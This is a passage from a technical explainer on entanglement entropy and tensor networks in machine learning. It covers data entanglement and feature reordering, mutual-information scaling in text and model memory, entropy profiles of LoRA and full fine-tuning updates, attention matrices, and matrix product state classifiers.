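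The theorem concerns canonical cuts, which separate a block produced by repeated halving from all the other features. With eight features, the blocks are 1–4, 5–8, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and the single features. Each of these cuts severs one bond of the tree, so the tree can supply an entropy of at most ln R there. The theorem has two parts:

- If the entropy of D across any canonical cut exceeds ln R + 2ε ln K + 2√(2ε), the suboptimality is greater than ε. Here K is the number of rows or columns of the matrix at that cut, whichever is smaller.
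- If the entropy is at most ε² ln R / (8N − 12) across every canonical cut, the suboptimality is at most ε.

Alexander and colleagues summarize this as saying that accurate prediction is possible if and only if the data have low entanglement under the canonical cuts, but the two parts of the theorem set very different thresholds for "low". For 2,048 features of two numbers each, with R = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the network is certain to fall short only if the entropy across the middle cut exceeds about 150, and certain to succeed only if every entropy is below about 0.000004. Between those values, the theorem doesn't determine whether the network can succeed. Alexander and colleagues show that entropies near ln R can be low enough if the singular values after the R-th are small, but that is a condition on approximate rank.

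### Estimating the entropy from samples

The matrix at the middle cut has 2^1024 rows in this example, but one can find its singular values without writing it out. Each example contributes y_m a_m ⊗ b_m, where a_m is the product of its features on one side of the cut and b_m the product of those on the other. The inner product of two such products is the product of the inner products of their features:

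a_m · a_m′ = Π_n (x_n^(m) · x_n^(m′)).

The labels and two M-by-M tables of these numbers, one for each side, determine the singular values. The number of steps grows as NM³ rather than exponentially with N.

It's harder to know whether M examples are enough. Alexander and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires a number of examples proportional to 1/‖D‖², where ‖D‖ is the length of the data tensor for the whole population. For N independent random bits coded as (1, 0) and (0, 1), ‖D‖² is 2^−N, so the guarantee needs more than 2^N examples. Real data are more regular than random bits, but an estimate from M examples is a sum of M products, so its entropy can't exceed ln M, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 examples. That is far below the threshold of 150, so no realistic sample could prove that the network in the example must fall short by 0.1.

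The case for entanglement therefore depends mostly on experiments. Alexander and colleagues repeatedly swapped the positions of two randomly chosen features in a two-class version of Speech Commands, a collection of recorded words. More swaps raised the average entropy across the canonical cuts and lowered the test accuracy of three networks: a convolutional network, a recurrent network called S4, and a self-attention network that compares only nearby positions. None of these is a tree tensor network, so the relation extends beyond the theorem's assumptions. However, shuffling destroys every kind of local order at once, so a simpler measure, such as the correlation between neighbouring features, might have predicted the same decline.

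### Reordering the features

The same reasoning suggests a way to improve a dataset by reordering its features. One would split the features into two equal halves with as little entropy between them as possible, then split each half the same way, and so on down to single features. There are far too many possible splits to try, so Alexander and colleagues replace the entropy with the sum of the absolute correlations between features on opposite sides. Each split then becomes a minimum balanced cut, the well-known problem of dividing a graph's points into equal halves while cutting connections of the least total weight. This problem is also hard to solve exactly, but good approximate methods exist, and the researchers applied one to audio with 50,000 features.

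The table gives test accuracy in per cent with the features in random order and after reordering:

| Dataset | Convolutional | S4 | Local attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 5.5 → 18.0 | 9.4 → 30.1 | 7.8 → 12.9 |
| dna | 82.5 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 89.1 | 79.2 → 85.7 |
| semeion | 77.7 → 80.0 | 82.5 → 89.7 | 60.9 → 78.0 |
| isolet | 91.0 → 92.5 | 92.3 → 93.4 | 82.0 → 89.0 |

With the recordings in their original order, the three networks scored 59.8, 69.6 and 48.1 per cent on Speech Commands, so reordering recovered between an eighth and a third of the accuracy lost to scrambling. Alexander and colleagues suspect that the rest depends on properties outside their theory, such as patterns that keep their meaning wherever they occur in a recording. On the other three datasets, which are standard benchmarks for tabular data, reordering helped every network, and in all but one case it helped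 more than IGTD, an earlier heuristic for arranging features. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, was still more accurate on all three, with 96, 91 and 95.2 per cent. Some of the gain may also come from undoing the random ordering used as the baseline, since semeion consists of scanned digits and dna of genetic sequences, both of which have a natural order.

The correlations ignore the labels, although the entropy of D depends on them. The earlier four-bit function, which equals 1 when x₁ = x₃ and x₂ = x₄, shows the difference. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, each bit is coded as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and matching inputs have the label +1 and the rest −1, then the entropy of D across the middle cut is ln 4 in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and ln 2 in the order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄. The entropy therefore identifies the better order. But every correlation between two bits is zero,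 so the algorithm has no basis for choosing an order. Alexander and colleagues report that their correlation measure agrees with the entropy in experiments, but the closer that agreement, the less their practical result depends on entanglement.

### Mutual information between two symbols

Alexander and colleagues didn't measure text, and they note that the best architectures for it are typically not local. Studies of text have mostly used mutual information,

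I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H is Shannon entropy. It is zero when X and Y are independent, and otherwise gives the average saving in describing one of them when the other is known.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, plotted the mutual information between two symbols against the distance d between them. It fell roughly as a power of d in English and French text, Bach's music and the human genome. They proved that a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, can't produce this pattern. Its mutual information typically falls as λ^(2d), where λ is below 1. Hidden Markov models have the same limitation.

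A simple grammar can produce correlations that decay as a power law with distance. Suppose the grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with q new ones. Two symbols a distance d apart usually have a common ancestor about log_q d steps back. Each step weakens their correlation by a constant factor, and a constant raised to the power log d is a power of d. Critical points in physics show similar power laws, which is why Lin and Tegmark compared language to a critical system. Their long-range signal had mundane sources, however. Poems seem to dominate it in the French sample, and markup in the Wikipedia sample.

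Later data are also mixed. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found that in a large collection of web pages, the mutual information between characters fell with distance d as d^−0.12 over at least a hundredfold range. In Wikipedia, they saw signs of a sharper fall beyond about 1,000 characters.

### Mutual information between two blocks

The information shared by two symbols can be a poor guide to how much a reader has to remember. *L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that repeats the same token, the unit of text a language model reads. Any two tokens, however far apart, share ln V of information, where V is the size of the vocabulary, but remembering one token is enough to predict all the rest. Shared information can also understate what a reader has to remember. If the third of three bits is the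 XOR of two random ones, no two bits share any information, yet the first two together determine the third.

Chen and colleagues therefore split a text of length L into two adjacent blocks, X and Y, and measure the mutual information between them. In the text of identical tokens, it is ln V at every length, which correctly indicates a memory of one token. They also construct two families of Gaussian distributions with the same power-law decay between single variables. The mutual information between blocks grows as a power of L in one family but only as log L in the other. Growth is also logarithmic in one-dimensional critical systems, so a power law between single symbols is not enough to show that language resembles them.

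### How mutual information differs from entanglement entropy

Entanglement entropy and mutual information both measure what two parts of a system have in common. In quantum mechanics, mutual information is the sum of the two parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. A system in a single definite state has zero entropy as a whole, and Zhang notes that the same holds for any single function of an image. The two parts have equal entropies, so their mutual information is exactly twice the entanglement entropy. A text generator's memory with χ possible states can carry at most ln χ of mutual information from past to future, just as a bond with χ values can carry at most ln χ of entanglement entropy.

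The entanglement entropy of a table can differ from the mutual information of its squared entries because probabilities have no signs. For example, the table with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) has squared entries that are all ¼. As probabilities, these describe two independent bits with zero mutual information. But the table's two singular values are equal, so its entanglement entropy is ln 2. In general, the mutual information can't exceed the entanglement entropy, but it can be much smaller.

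Mutual information has the advantage of not depending on how the data is coded, since any one-to-one relabelling of either side leaves it unchanged. However, it can miss dependencies that matter for classification. Two independent random bits have no mutual information even if the task is to compute their XOR, which is why Alexander and colleagues put labels into their tensor. A language model predicts the text itself rather than separate labels, so the mutual information between earlier and later text is directly relevant.

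### Measuring the exponent

Nobody can count how often whole pages of text occur, so Chen and colleagues use the probabilities q of a language model instead of the true ones. Their direct estimate is the average of

ln q(Y | X) − ln q(Y),

which is how much more probable the second block becomes once the model has the first. It equals the true mutual information plus the model's error on Y alone, minus its error on Y given X. The two errors don't generally cancel, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

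q(Y) is also a problem because, without X, the model treats Y as the start of a text, although Y may begin in the middle of a sentence. Chen and colleagues correct the probabilities of the first two tokens using counts of token pairs. Their other estimate avoids q(Y) by comparing the probability of Y after the first block of its own passage with its probability after blocks from other passages.

They applied both methods to books from before 1919 and to Wikipedia, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. The mutual information grew approximately as L^β over thousands of tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts these exponents at about 0.57 to 0.76. Hilberg proposed 0.5 in 1990 from measurements on about 100 characters, and later estimates from compression programs were near 0.95.

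Lufkin and colleagues extended the measurements to a thousandfold range of lengths. They used four language models on 500 books and 500 scientific documents, and found exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for the books and 0.56 to 0.63 for the scientific documents. They also varied the lengths of the two blocks separately. If text has the same structure at every scale, multiplying both lengths by λ should multiply the information by λ^β, and the data followed this rule closely. Shuffling chunks of the earlier text reduced the information, even though it kept every word and left the nearest chunk in place.

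The exponent remains uncertain, partly because it is measured with a neural network. Chen and colleagues argue that model error grows with length and so makes their exponents too low. If so, better models should give higher exponents, but in Lufkin and colleagues' results, the larger model of each family gave the lower exponent on both kinds of text. Computer code and formal proofs don't follow a power law. Even for ordinary language, *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds entropy growth compatible with a logarithmic-power form, which is hard to distinguish from a power law over a limited range of lengths.

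### How much a model has to remember

Chen and colleagues used this growth to derive a requirement on language models, which they call the L²M condition. They define a model's history state as the smallest set of stored numbers, apart from the current token, through which earlier text can affect later predictions. In a transformer, this is the cache of keys and values, which gains an entry for every token. State-space models such as Mamba instead update a fixed-size state as they read, much like recurrent networks.

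All the information that the model carries from X to Y has to pass through the history state z and the current token. Passing information through an intermediate step can't increase it, so

I(X;Y) ≤ C dim(z) + ln V,

where dim(z) is the number of stored numbers and C depends on how much each can hold. If the mutual information in text grows as L^β, then dim(z) must grow at least that fast for a model to keep capturing all of it. With β = 0.6, a text ten times as long needs a state about four times as large. Chen and colleagues' physics abstract, *Mutual Information Scaling Law for Long-Context Language Modeling*, compares this bound with the way entanglement determines which tensor networks can represent a quantum state.

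A transformer satisfies the condition because its cache grows in proportion to L. A state-space model of fixed size fails it once the text is long enough, and only a larger model can meet it at that length. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues point out that neither design matches the minimum, since a transformer stores more than L^β, which requires computation that grows as L². They leave open whether a design between the two could do better. Some current models already mix the two kinds of memory. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that Lufkin and colleagues used, has a fixed-size state in 24 of its 32 layers and full attention in the other eight, so its total state still grows with L.

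### Transformers and state-space models compared

To test the condition, Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of model on artificial Gaussian data with power-law mutual information, for which they could calculate the exact error. GPT-2, a transformer, had about the same error on sequences of all lengths from 256 to 4,096 tokens. Small Mamba models did about as well as GPT-2 on short sequences but worse on long ones, where only much larger Mamba models kept up.

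They then trained on books, with 4,096 tokens at a time. Lower loss means better prediction:

| Model | Type | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | transformer | 2.977 |
| Mamba, 130 million | state-space | 3.111 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | transformer | 2.771 |
| Mamba, 370 million | state-space | 2.875 |
| Mamba, 790 million | state-space | 2.766 |

Where the errors occur in the text is more informative than their average. GPT-2 and the smallest Mamba predicted early tokens about equally well, but the transformer did better later in the text. GPT-2 Medium, with less than half as many weights as the largest Mamba, started behind it but had caught up by the later positions. Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't make Mamba the worse design, since a larger Mamba can still need fewer computing resources to run on long texts.

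These results agree with the direction of the theory but don't test the bound itself. Chen and colleagues' fits for unequal blocks put the mutual information in 4,096 tokens of text at roughly 2,000 bits. The smallest Mamba's state contains about 590,000 numbers, or 19 million bits at 32-bit precision, about 9,000 times as much. If every bit were usable and β were 0.7, the state would fill up only after more than a billion tokens. No network uses its memory that efficiently, but the capacity is so far above what 4,096 tokens require that the shortfall at that length probably reflects how well the model learns to write to its state and read from it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

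### What a match leaves unexplained

A match between data and architecture helps explain why a kind of network can succeed. Audio has low entropy across the cuts that a local network handles well, and a transformer's memory grows at least as fast as the information in text. Like the capacity bounds, these facts don't depend on the trained weights. For example, the data tensor is the same for two networks that solve a task in different ways. Of the four tests, these methods do best on prediction, and reordering the features changes performance. But they fail the requirement that the quantity can be computed on a trained network.

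A more direct approach is to measure how much a particular model gains from longer context. Scheibner and colleagues did this while training a model with 1.7 billion weights. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. This shows when the model learned to use distant text, but not which parts of the network use it or what they extract. Lufkin and colleagues suggest comparing the structure of information in text with the structure of a transformer's cache, which would extend the method to the inside of a trained model.

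## Entropy profiles of the weight changes made by fine-tuning

Capacity bounds and measurements of data don't describe the weights that training produces. In *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated entanglement entropy from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. They call the result artificial entanglement and describe it as "purely a mathematical quantity". (The first author, Min Chen, is not the Chen who measured mutual information in text.)

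### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of examples, such as instructions with good replies. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterwards, the update is ΔW = W − W₀. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW vary freely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W₀ and writes the update as

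ΔW = (α/r) B A,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed number that sets the scale. The rank of ΔW then can't exceed r. A 2048 × 2048 update has about 4.2 million entries, but with r = 16 LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) traces the method to the hypothesis that the updates fine-tuning needs have a low intrinsic rank.

LoRA often does as well as full fine-tuning on the target task, though *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found a gap on harder tasks such as writing code. Chen and colleagues asked whether the two methods produce the same kind of update and, if not, why their results are so similar.

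### From a weight change to a profile

Their procedure treats a single matrix as if it were a long chain of particles:

1. Factor the numbers of rows and columns into primes. Since 2048 = 2¹¹, 11 binary digits label the row and 11 more label the column, and ΔW becomes a tensor with 22 two-valued indices.
2. Turn this tensor into a matrix product state by successive SVDs, with the row digits first.
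3. Compute the entanglement entropy at each of the 21 cuts.
4. Plot the entropy against the position of the cut.

Truncating the bonds of the same chain could compress the matrix, but here the chain is used only to measure entropy. Dividing the natural-log entropies by ln 2 converts them to bits, which are easier to read. A 2048 × 2048 matrix of independent random numbers has an arch-shaped entropy profile. It rises by almost one bit per index from either end and reaches about 10.3 bits in the middle, where the maximum possible is 11. Chen and colleagues call this linear growth a volume law, with binary digits in place of particles.

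The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta language model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from Tulu3, a collection of instructions and replies. LoRA, with r = 256 and α = 16, changed only the query and value matrices. Its learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, so that the two methods reached about the same test loss. An 8-billion-weight Llama model and a second dataset, the reasoning collection OpenThoughts3, gave similar patterns.

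Under both methods the profile rises steeply from each end but dips in the middle, a dip Chen and colleagues call the entanglement valley. Over 1,000 training steps it deepened under LoRA and became shallower under full fine-tuning. By the end of full fine-tuning it had almost vanished from the value matrices but was still clear in the query matrices.

However, the direction of drift under LoRA depends partly on α, so it doesn't cleanly distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues raised α to 256, the dip deepened less in the query matrices and became shallower in the value matrices, as it does under full fine-tuning.

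### How much of the dip comes from rank

The middle cut puts all 11 row digits on one side and all 11 column digits on the other, so the matrix at this cut is ΔW itself. With r = 256, ΔW has at most 256 nonzero singular values, so the entropy is at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Chen and colleagues prove this bound in an appendix.

We can extend the calculation to the neighbouring cuts. After 10 indices, one row digit has moved over to the column side. Each of the 256 column-times-row terms in BA then splits into at most two products, one for each value of that digit, which allows a rank of 512 and an entropy of 9 bits. After 9 indices the same argument allows 1,024 products, but the left side now has only 2⁹ = 512 possible values, so the cap is again 9. The table gives the largest possible entropy in bits:

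| Cut after index | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 2048 × 2048 matrix | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Rank 256 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Rank 16 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Rank alone therefore puts a dip in the cap, before the model has learned anything.

A variant of LoRA from the same study tests this arithmetic. It writes A as two smaller tensors, which divide the 11 column digits into groups of five and six and are joined by a bond of dimension χ, which Chen and colleagues set equal to r. When both are 4, the extra bond caps the entropy at 2 bits at a second cut, between the two groups, while the cuts on either side allow 3 bits. When both are 32, the cap at the second cut is 5 bits, which is no lower than the cap to its right, so it doesn't force a second dip. The measured profiles had two dips at rank 4 and a single, smoother one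 at rank 32.

The cap doesn't explain how deep the dip is or how it changes. The cap stays the same throughout training, while the measured dip deepens. By step 1,000 the entropy had also stopped growing with r, even though a larger r raises the cap. This plateau suggests that LoRA could have represented more entropy than the trained weight changes had, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it is fundamentally unable to represent the full entanglement.

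The cap also doesn't explain the dip under full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit and could reach 11 bits in the middle. A more general inequality covers both methods. Moving one two-valued index across a cut changes the entropy by at most one bit, so if the ordinary singular values of ΔW give S bits, the entropy k cuts away from the middle is at most S + k. The cuts next to the middle can't exceed 10 bits, so a dip in the middle means that the entropy there is below 10 bits, and thus below the 10.3 bits of a random matrix. The dip under full fine-tuning therefore shows that a limited number of directions dominate the update.

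One would expect this from the way training works. Shuttleworth and colleagues show that, for plain gradient descent, the first full fine-tuning step is a sum of column-times-row products, one for each token in the batch. Similar tokens contribute similar products, so a few directions can easily dominate. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so ΔW is zero before training and has no entropy. After one step, ΔW is proportional to the full fine-tuning step multiplied by AᵀA. Chen and colleagues explain the dip "at initialization" by assuming that A and B are both random, but standard LoRA doesn't start that way.

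### The order of rows and columns

The entropy at every cut except the middle one depends on the arbitrary numbering of the rows and columns. For example, a 4 × 4 update has rank 1 if every column is a multiple of (1, 1, 0, 0). If its rows are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11, the second row digit has no effect on the entries, so the cut after the first digit has an entropy of 0. Swapping the second and fourth rows changes the pattern to (1, 0, 0, 1). An entry is now nonzero only when the two row digits agree, so the same cut has an entropy of 1 bit. The middle cut has an entropy of 0 in both orders.

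In a neural network this numbering is arbitrary, because renumbering the coordinates of its internal vectors doesn't change its outputs. Chen and colleagues call their measure basis-independent, which is true of rotations within either side of a given cut, but reordering the rows generally mixes the two sides, except at the middle cut. They also report that the singular values at various cuts depart from the distribution expected of random matrices, and attribute this to learned structure. Without a comparison against shuffled rows and columns, it's unclear how much of that structure depends on the numbering.

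Even the middle cut depends partly on coding. Doubling one coordinate of the value vectors and halving the weights that read it leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it doubles one row of ΔW and so changes the entropy. Still, the middle cut is by far the most stable part of the profile, and it requires only an ordinary SVD.

### Plain singular values and forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by ordinary SVD more than a year before the entanglement study. They looked mainly at W rather than ΔW, and considered both its singular values and the directions of its singular vectors. They checked whether the singular vector for each of the ten largest singular values after fine-tuning resembled any singular vector of W₀, and called it an intruder dimension if it resembled none. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions in RoBERTa, a small language model, and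 in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA2, while full fine-tuning produced almost none.

They then linked these directions to forgetting, measured here as the rise in the model's loss on text like its original training data. In RoBERTa, across learning rates and training times, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. An intervention supported the view that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. In a LLaMA2 model trained on mathematics with r = 256, they scaled the top intruder dimension in each matrix down to 30 per cent of its strength. Forgetting fell by 33.3 per cent and test accuracy by 0.1 per cent. In RoBERTa they also scaled down neighbouring singular vectors that came from the original model, and forgetting rose.

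An appendix to the same paper covers much of what the entropy profile measures. Shuttleworth and colleagues computed the effective rank of ΔW, which is an exponential of an entropy of its singular values and so is closely related to e^S at the middle cut. In RoBERTa with r = 768, the effective rank stayed below 50 when α was fixed at 8 and was above 100 when α = 2r. Under full fine-tuning it was above 400. This matches a dip that is deep at small α and shallower at large α or under full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' default of α = 16 with r = 256 is a thirty-second of the recommended 2r, so it falls in the range where effective rank was already known to be low. Shuttleworth and colleagues also concluded that effective rank was not enough to explain how the two methods' behaviour differs.

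A simple example shows why. Suppose the largest singular value of W₀ is 10, and ΔW is one column times one row with a singular value of 12. ΔW strengthens something the model already had if it points along W₀'s leading direction, but it typically creates an intruder dimension if its direction is spread thinly over all the existing ones. With a singular value of 0.1, it would do very little either way. The entropy of ΔW at the middle cut is zero in all these cases because it doesn't depend on the update's size or its direction relative to W₀.

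In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the singular values of W₀ to predict how large the update's largest singular value must be before an intruder dimension appears in a given layer. Across 18 LoRA updates in seven models, the prediction was within a factor of two of the observed threshold in 82 per cent of cases, but a much cruder estimate, the median observed threshold for each update, was equally close in 83 per cent. The formula's ability to separate layers with intruder dimensions from layers without them is better evidence: it scored 0.89 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over so many directions that none of them reaches the threshold. A training rule based on the formula reduced forgetting by 62 per cent in the most fragile model without reducing task performance.

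The number of intruder dimensions in a layer also doesn't reliably indicate the layer's share of the update. *VeFA* (2025) found intruder dimensions again in the query and value matrices of a larger RoBERTa model, but a layer with a moderate number of them could account for a large share of the update, and the reverse also occurred.

The entropy at the middle cut can still be useful. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked an effective rank that equals e^S at that cut, in eight Llama and Qwen models learning to solve mathematical problems. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given solutions, the effective rank rose at intermediate learning rates after about 25 steps and fell at very small or very large ones. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries its own solutions and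 is rewarded for correct ones, it fell at every learning rate.

Liu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and traced the difference to a single step in the reinforcement learning method that subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same problem. They used this result, together with measurements of how fast the singular vectors rotate, to design a separate optimizer setting for each kind of training. In most of their experiments, these settings performed best among the methods compared. This work passes the test of predicting or changing behaviour better than anything in the entanglement study, and it uses the ordinary singular values of a matrix, without a chain of binary digits.

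### Entropy in attention matrices

Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to attention matrices. For a text of T tokens, an attention matrix A has T rows and T columns. Each row holds the weights that one token gives to the others, and these weights add up to 1. The rows and columns follow the order of the text, which avoids the problem of arbitrary order, and the first binary digit separates the first half of the text from the second.

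The entropy was low at every cut in the attention heads that Chen and colleagues examined. (A head is one of several attention matrices that a layer computes in parallel.) The entropy hardly changed during training or when α varied from 8 to 64. It was low partly because of the causal mask, which stops tokens from drawing on later ones and sets nearly half of the matrix to zero. When the team recomputed attention without the mask, the entropy rose substantially in some heads and stayed almost the same in others.

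They also proved a theorem about how the entropy at the row–column cut grows with the length of the text:

S(A) = σ²/(1 + σ²) · log T + constant,

up to a correction that vanishes as T grows. Here σ measures how uneven the attention weights are. It is the standard deviation of the exponentiated query–key scores divided by their mean.

The proof splits A into two parts. One is the uniform matrix with every entry equal to 1/T, which has a single singular value of 1. The other holds the random departures from uniformity, and has about T small singular values whose squares add up to σ². After normalization, the uniform part has a weight of 1/(1 + σ²), and the remaining σ²/(1 + σ²) is spread over about T terms of similar size. Spreading a weight w over T terms contributes about w log T to the entropy, which gives the formula. With σ = 1 and T = 1,024, the terms in the proof add up to about 5.6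 bits out of a possible 10, and each doubling of T adds half a bit. (The constant printed with the theorem counts one of these terms twice, which doesn't affect the growth.)

The assumptions come from *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024), which studies attention before any training. The query and key weights are random, the token vectors are perpendicular and of length one, the text has no more tokens than each vector has coordinates, and there is no causal mask. The paper's experiments found that the gap between the largest singular value and the rest persists when the token vectors aren't perpendicular, and that deeper layers have additional large singular values, which the theorem doesn't account for. Under two common ways of choosing the initial weights, attention becomes uniform as the network widens, so σ tends to zero and the logarithmic term disappears.

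These measurements don't test the theorem's prediction, because Chen and colleagues measured trained models with a mask, and the theorem describes an untrained layer. They also moved the cut through matrices of a fixed size, whereas the theorem fixes the cut and lets T grow.

Chen and colleagues call the result the Attention Cardy Formula, after a formula for critical quantum systems in which entropy also grows as the logarithm of length. They suggest that this growth helps a model keep dependencies between distant tokens. But the entries of A in the theorem are independent random numbers, except that each row sums to 1. The logarithm comes from noise spread over T terms and doesn't require any relation between distant tokens.

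The contrast Chen and colleagues draw between an area law in attention and a volume law in the weights also depends on the unit of length. Doubling T adds one binary row digit, so growth proportional to log T is proportional to the number of digits, which they call a volume law in the weight matrices. The low values they measured in attention are real, but at the row–column cut the theorem describes the same kind of scaling as in the weights, with a smaller slope.

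### The comparison with black holes

LoRA and full fine-tuning leave different entropy profiles in the weight updates, but the entropy of the attention matrices and of the attention layer's output barely changes. Chen and colleagues compare this to the no-hair theorem in general relativity. Under that theorem, mass, electric charge and angular momentum completely determine a stationary black hole, and no other detail, or "hair", of the matter that formed it can be detected from outside. They propose that attention averages out the internal differences, and that this is why LoRA works so well with so few trainable parameters.

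The parallel is loose, because two attention matrices with the same entropy can do different things. If every token attends only to itself, A is the identity matrix. If each token instead attends to one other token, and no two attend to the same one, A is a permutation of the identity and has the same singular values. The entropy at the row–column cut is log T in both cases, but the layer passes on different information. The no-hair theorem, by contrast, fixes the whole exterior of the black hole, not just one number calculated from it. The value matrix also plays no part in computing its own layer's attention weights, so a change to it could affect A only in later layers.

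A simpler explanation for the stable entropy is that fine-tuning makes small changes. Attention depends on W₀ + ΔW, so if ΔW is small, A stays close to what it was, whatever the profile of ΔW. The profile doesn't show the size of ΔW, because normalizing the singular values removes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports small changes, though for reinforcement learning. LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did, and neither method moved any single weight by more than 1 per cent of the typical spread of the original weights.

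In Chen and colleagues' test of extreme settings, the attention entropy stayed almost flat at α = 512 but rose sharply in several heads early in training at α = 4,096, where the same B and A produce an update 256 times as large as at the default setting. They interpret this rise as the limit of the no-hair property, but it would also be expected if attention had been stable only because the updates were small. Adding random updates of the same size to the original weights would help separate the two explanations. If the attention entropy stayed just as flat, its stability would not be evidence of anything specific to LoRA or to what the model had learned.

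## Matrix product state classifiers and what can be read from them

A matrix product state (MPS) that classifies images is built as a chain of tensors from the start. Because the model is already a tensor network, researchers don't have to choose which tensor to study, and they can calculate many of its entropies and probabilities exactly. To calculate an entropy profile for a weight update, by contrast, they have to rewrite a matrix as a chain that the model itself doesn't use.

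### Training a chain to classify images

Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, trained such a model on the MNIST digits. They turn each pixel, whose value x runs from 0 for white to 1 for black, into a vector of length one:

φ(x) = (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)).

As in a convolutional arithmetic circuit, the score for each class is a weighted sum of all products that take one entry from each pixel's vector. The weights are the entries of a tensor W. A white pixel becomes the vector (1, 0) and a black pixel becomes (0, 1), so the score of a purely black-and-white image is a single entry of W. W is therefore a complete table of outputs for such images. Stoudenmire and Schwab shrank the digits to 14 by 14 pixels, which still gives W about 10^59 entries per class. Written as an MPS with bond dimension 120, W takes about 5.6 million numbers. One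 tensor in the chain has an extra index for the class.

Training sweeps back and forth along the chain, a method borrowed from the density-matrix renormalization group, which physicists use to find quantum states:

1. Merge two neighbouring tensors by contracting the bond between them.
2. Hold the rest of the chain fixed and adjust the merged tensor by gradient descent to reduce the squared error of the scores.
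3. Split the merged tensor in two with an SVD and drop the smallest singular values.
4. Move one position along and repeat.

The third step lets each bond grow or shrink according to how many large singular values the task requires. Two or three sweeps were usually enough. The test error was about 5 per cent with a maximum bond dimension of 10, 2 per cent with 20 and 0.97 per cent with 120.

### Exact probabilities from a generative chain

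A generative model gives every possible input a probability. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, borrow the rule that quantum mechanics uses for measurements:

P(v) = Ψ(v)² / Z, with Z = Σ_v Ψ(v)²,

where Ψ is an MPS over N bits. Z has 2^N terms, but it is the scalar product of the chain with itself, which is cheap to compute exactly. Restricted Boltzmann machines generally need approximate sampling for this.

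The same kind of contraction gives the probability of any few features, summed over all the others. It also gives conditional probabilities, which Han and colleagues used to generate images one pixel at a time and to fill in missing parts. They trained one chain on the 30 4-by-4-pixel images that contain only vertical bars or only horizontal stripes. The chain then generated a million samples, all among those 30 images.

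Digits were harder, and many of the generated images were not recognizable with 1,000 training images and a maximum bond dimension of 800. The model restored missing columns better than missing rows, and it learned patterns within a row earlier than patterns between rows. Han and colleagues had flattened the images row by row, which puts vertically adjacent pixels 28 positions apart.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

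MPS models still trail ordinary networks on simple images. In *Geometric Prototype Learning in Quantum Hilbert Space with Matrix Product States* (2026), a set of generative MPS models, one per class, classified 84.8 per cent of Fashion-MNIST test images correctly, compared with 87.7 per cent for a fully connected network and 90.4 per cent for a convolutional network. Looking up the most similar training images, with no learned representation, gave 83.1 per cent.

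There is little evidence from larger tasks. Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026) found in their review, *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, that most evaluations use small datasets such as MNIST, and that tensor networks are largely absent from state-of-the-art AI. They blame a shortage of usable software, suitable hardware and practical testing, and see no fundamental theoretical limit. But scale already causes difficulties with small images. In *(MPO)$^2$* (2026), which builds polynomial models from a related kind of chain, the second-order training method had to be dropped for the CIFAR colour photographs because the inputs had too many dimensions.

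*Tensor networks for unsupervised machine learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers one reply to the charge of weak results. It compares generative models by the average negative log-probability they assign to unseen black-and-white digits, where lower is better. A single MPS scored 101.5, a restricted Boltzmann machine about 86.3 and PixelCNN, a convolutional network, 81.3. The gap of 20 between the MPS and PixelCNN means the MPS gave a typical image a probability several hundred million times smaller. Liu and colleagues then used a separate MPS to model each pixel's probability given the earlier pixels, and exponentiated the outputs. This model scored 84.1, and 81.8 with added convolutional structure.

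That nearly closes the gap, but the new model is harder to interpret than a single chain. It still gives exact probabilities for complete images, but the exponentials make it impossible to sum out an arbitrary pixel by a simple contraction, so the probabilities of individual features and pairs of features can no longer be computed efficiently.

### Three features worked by hand

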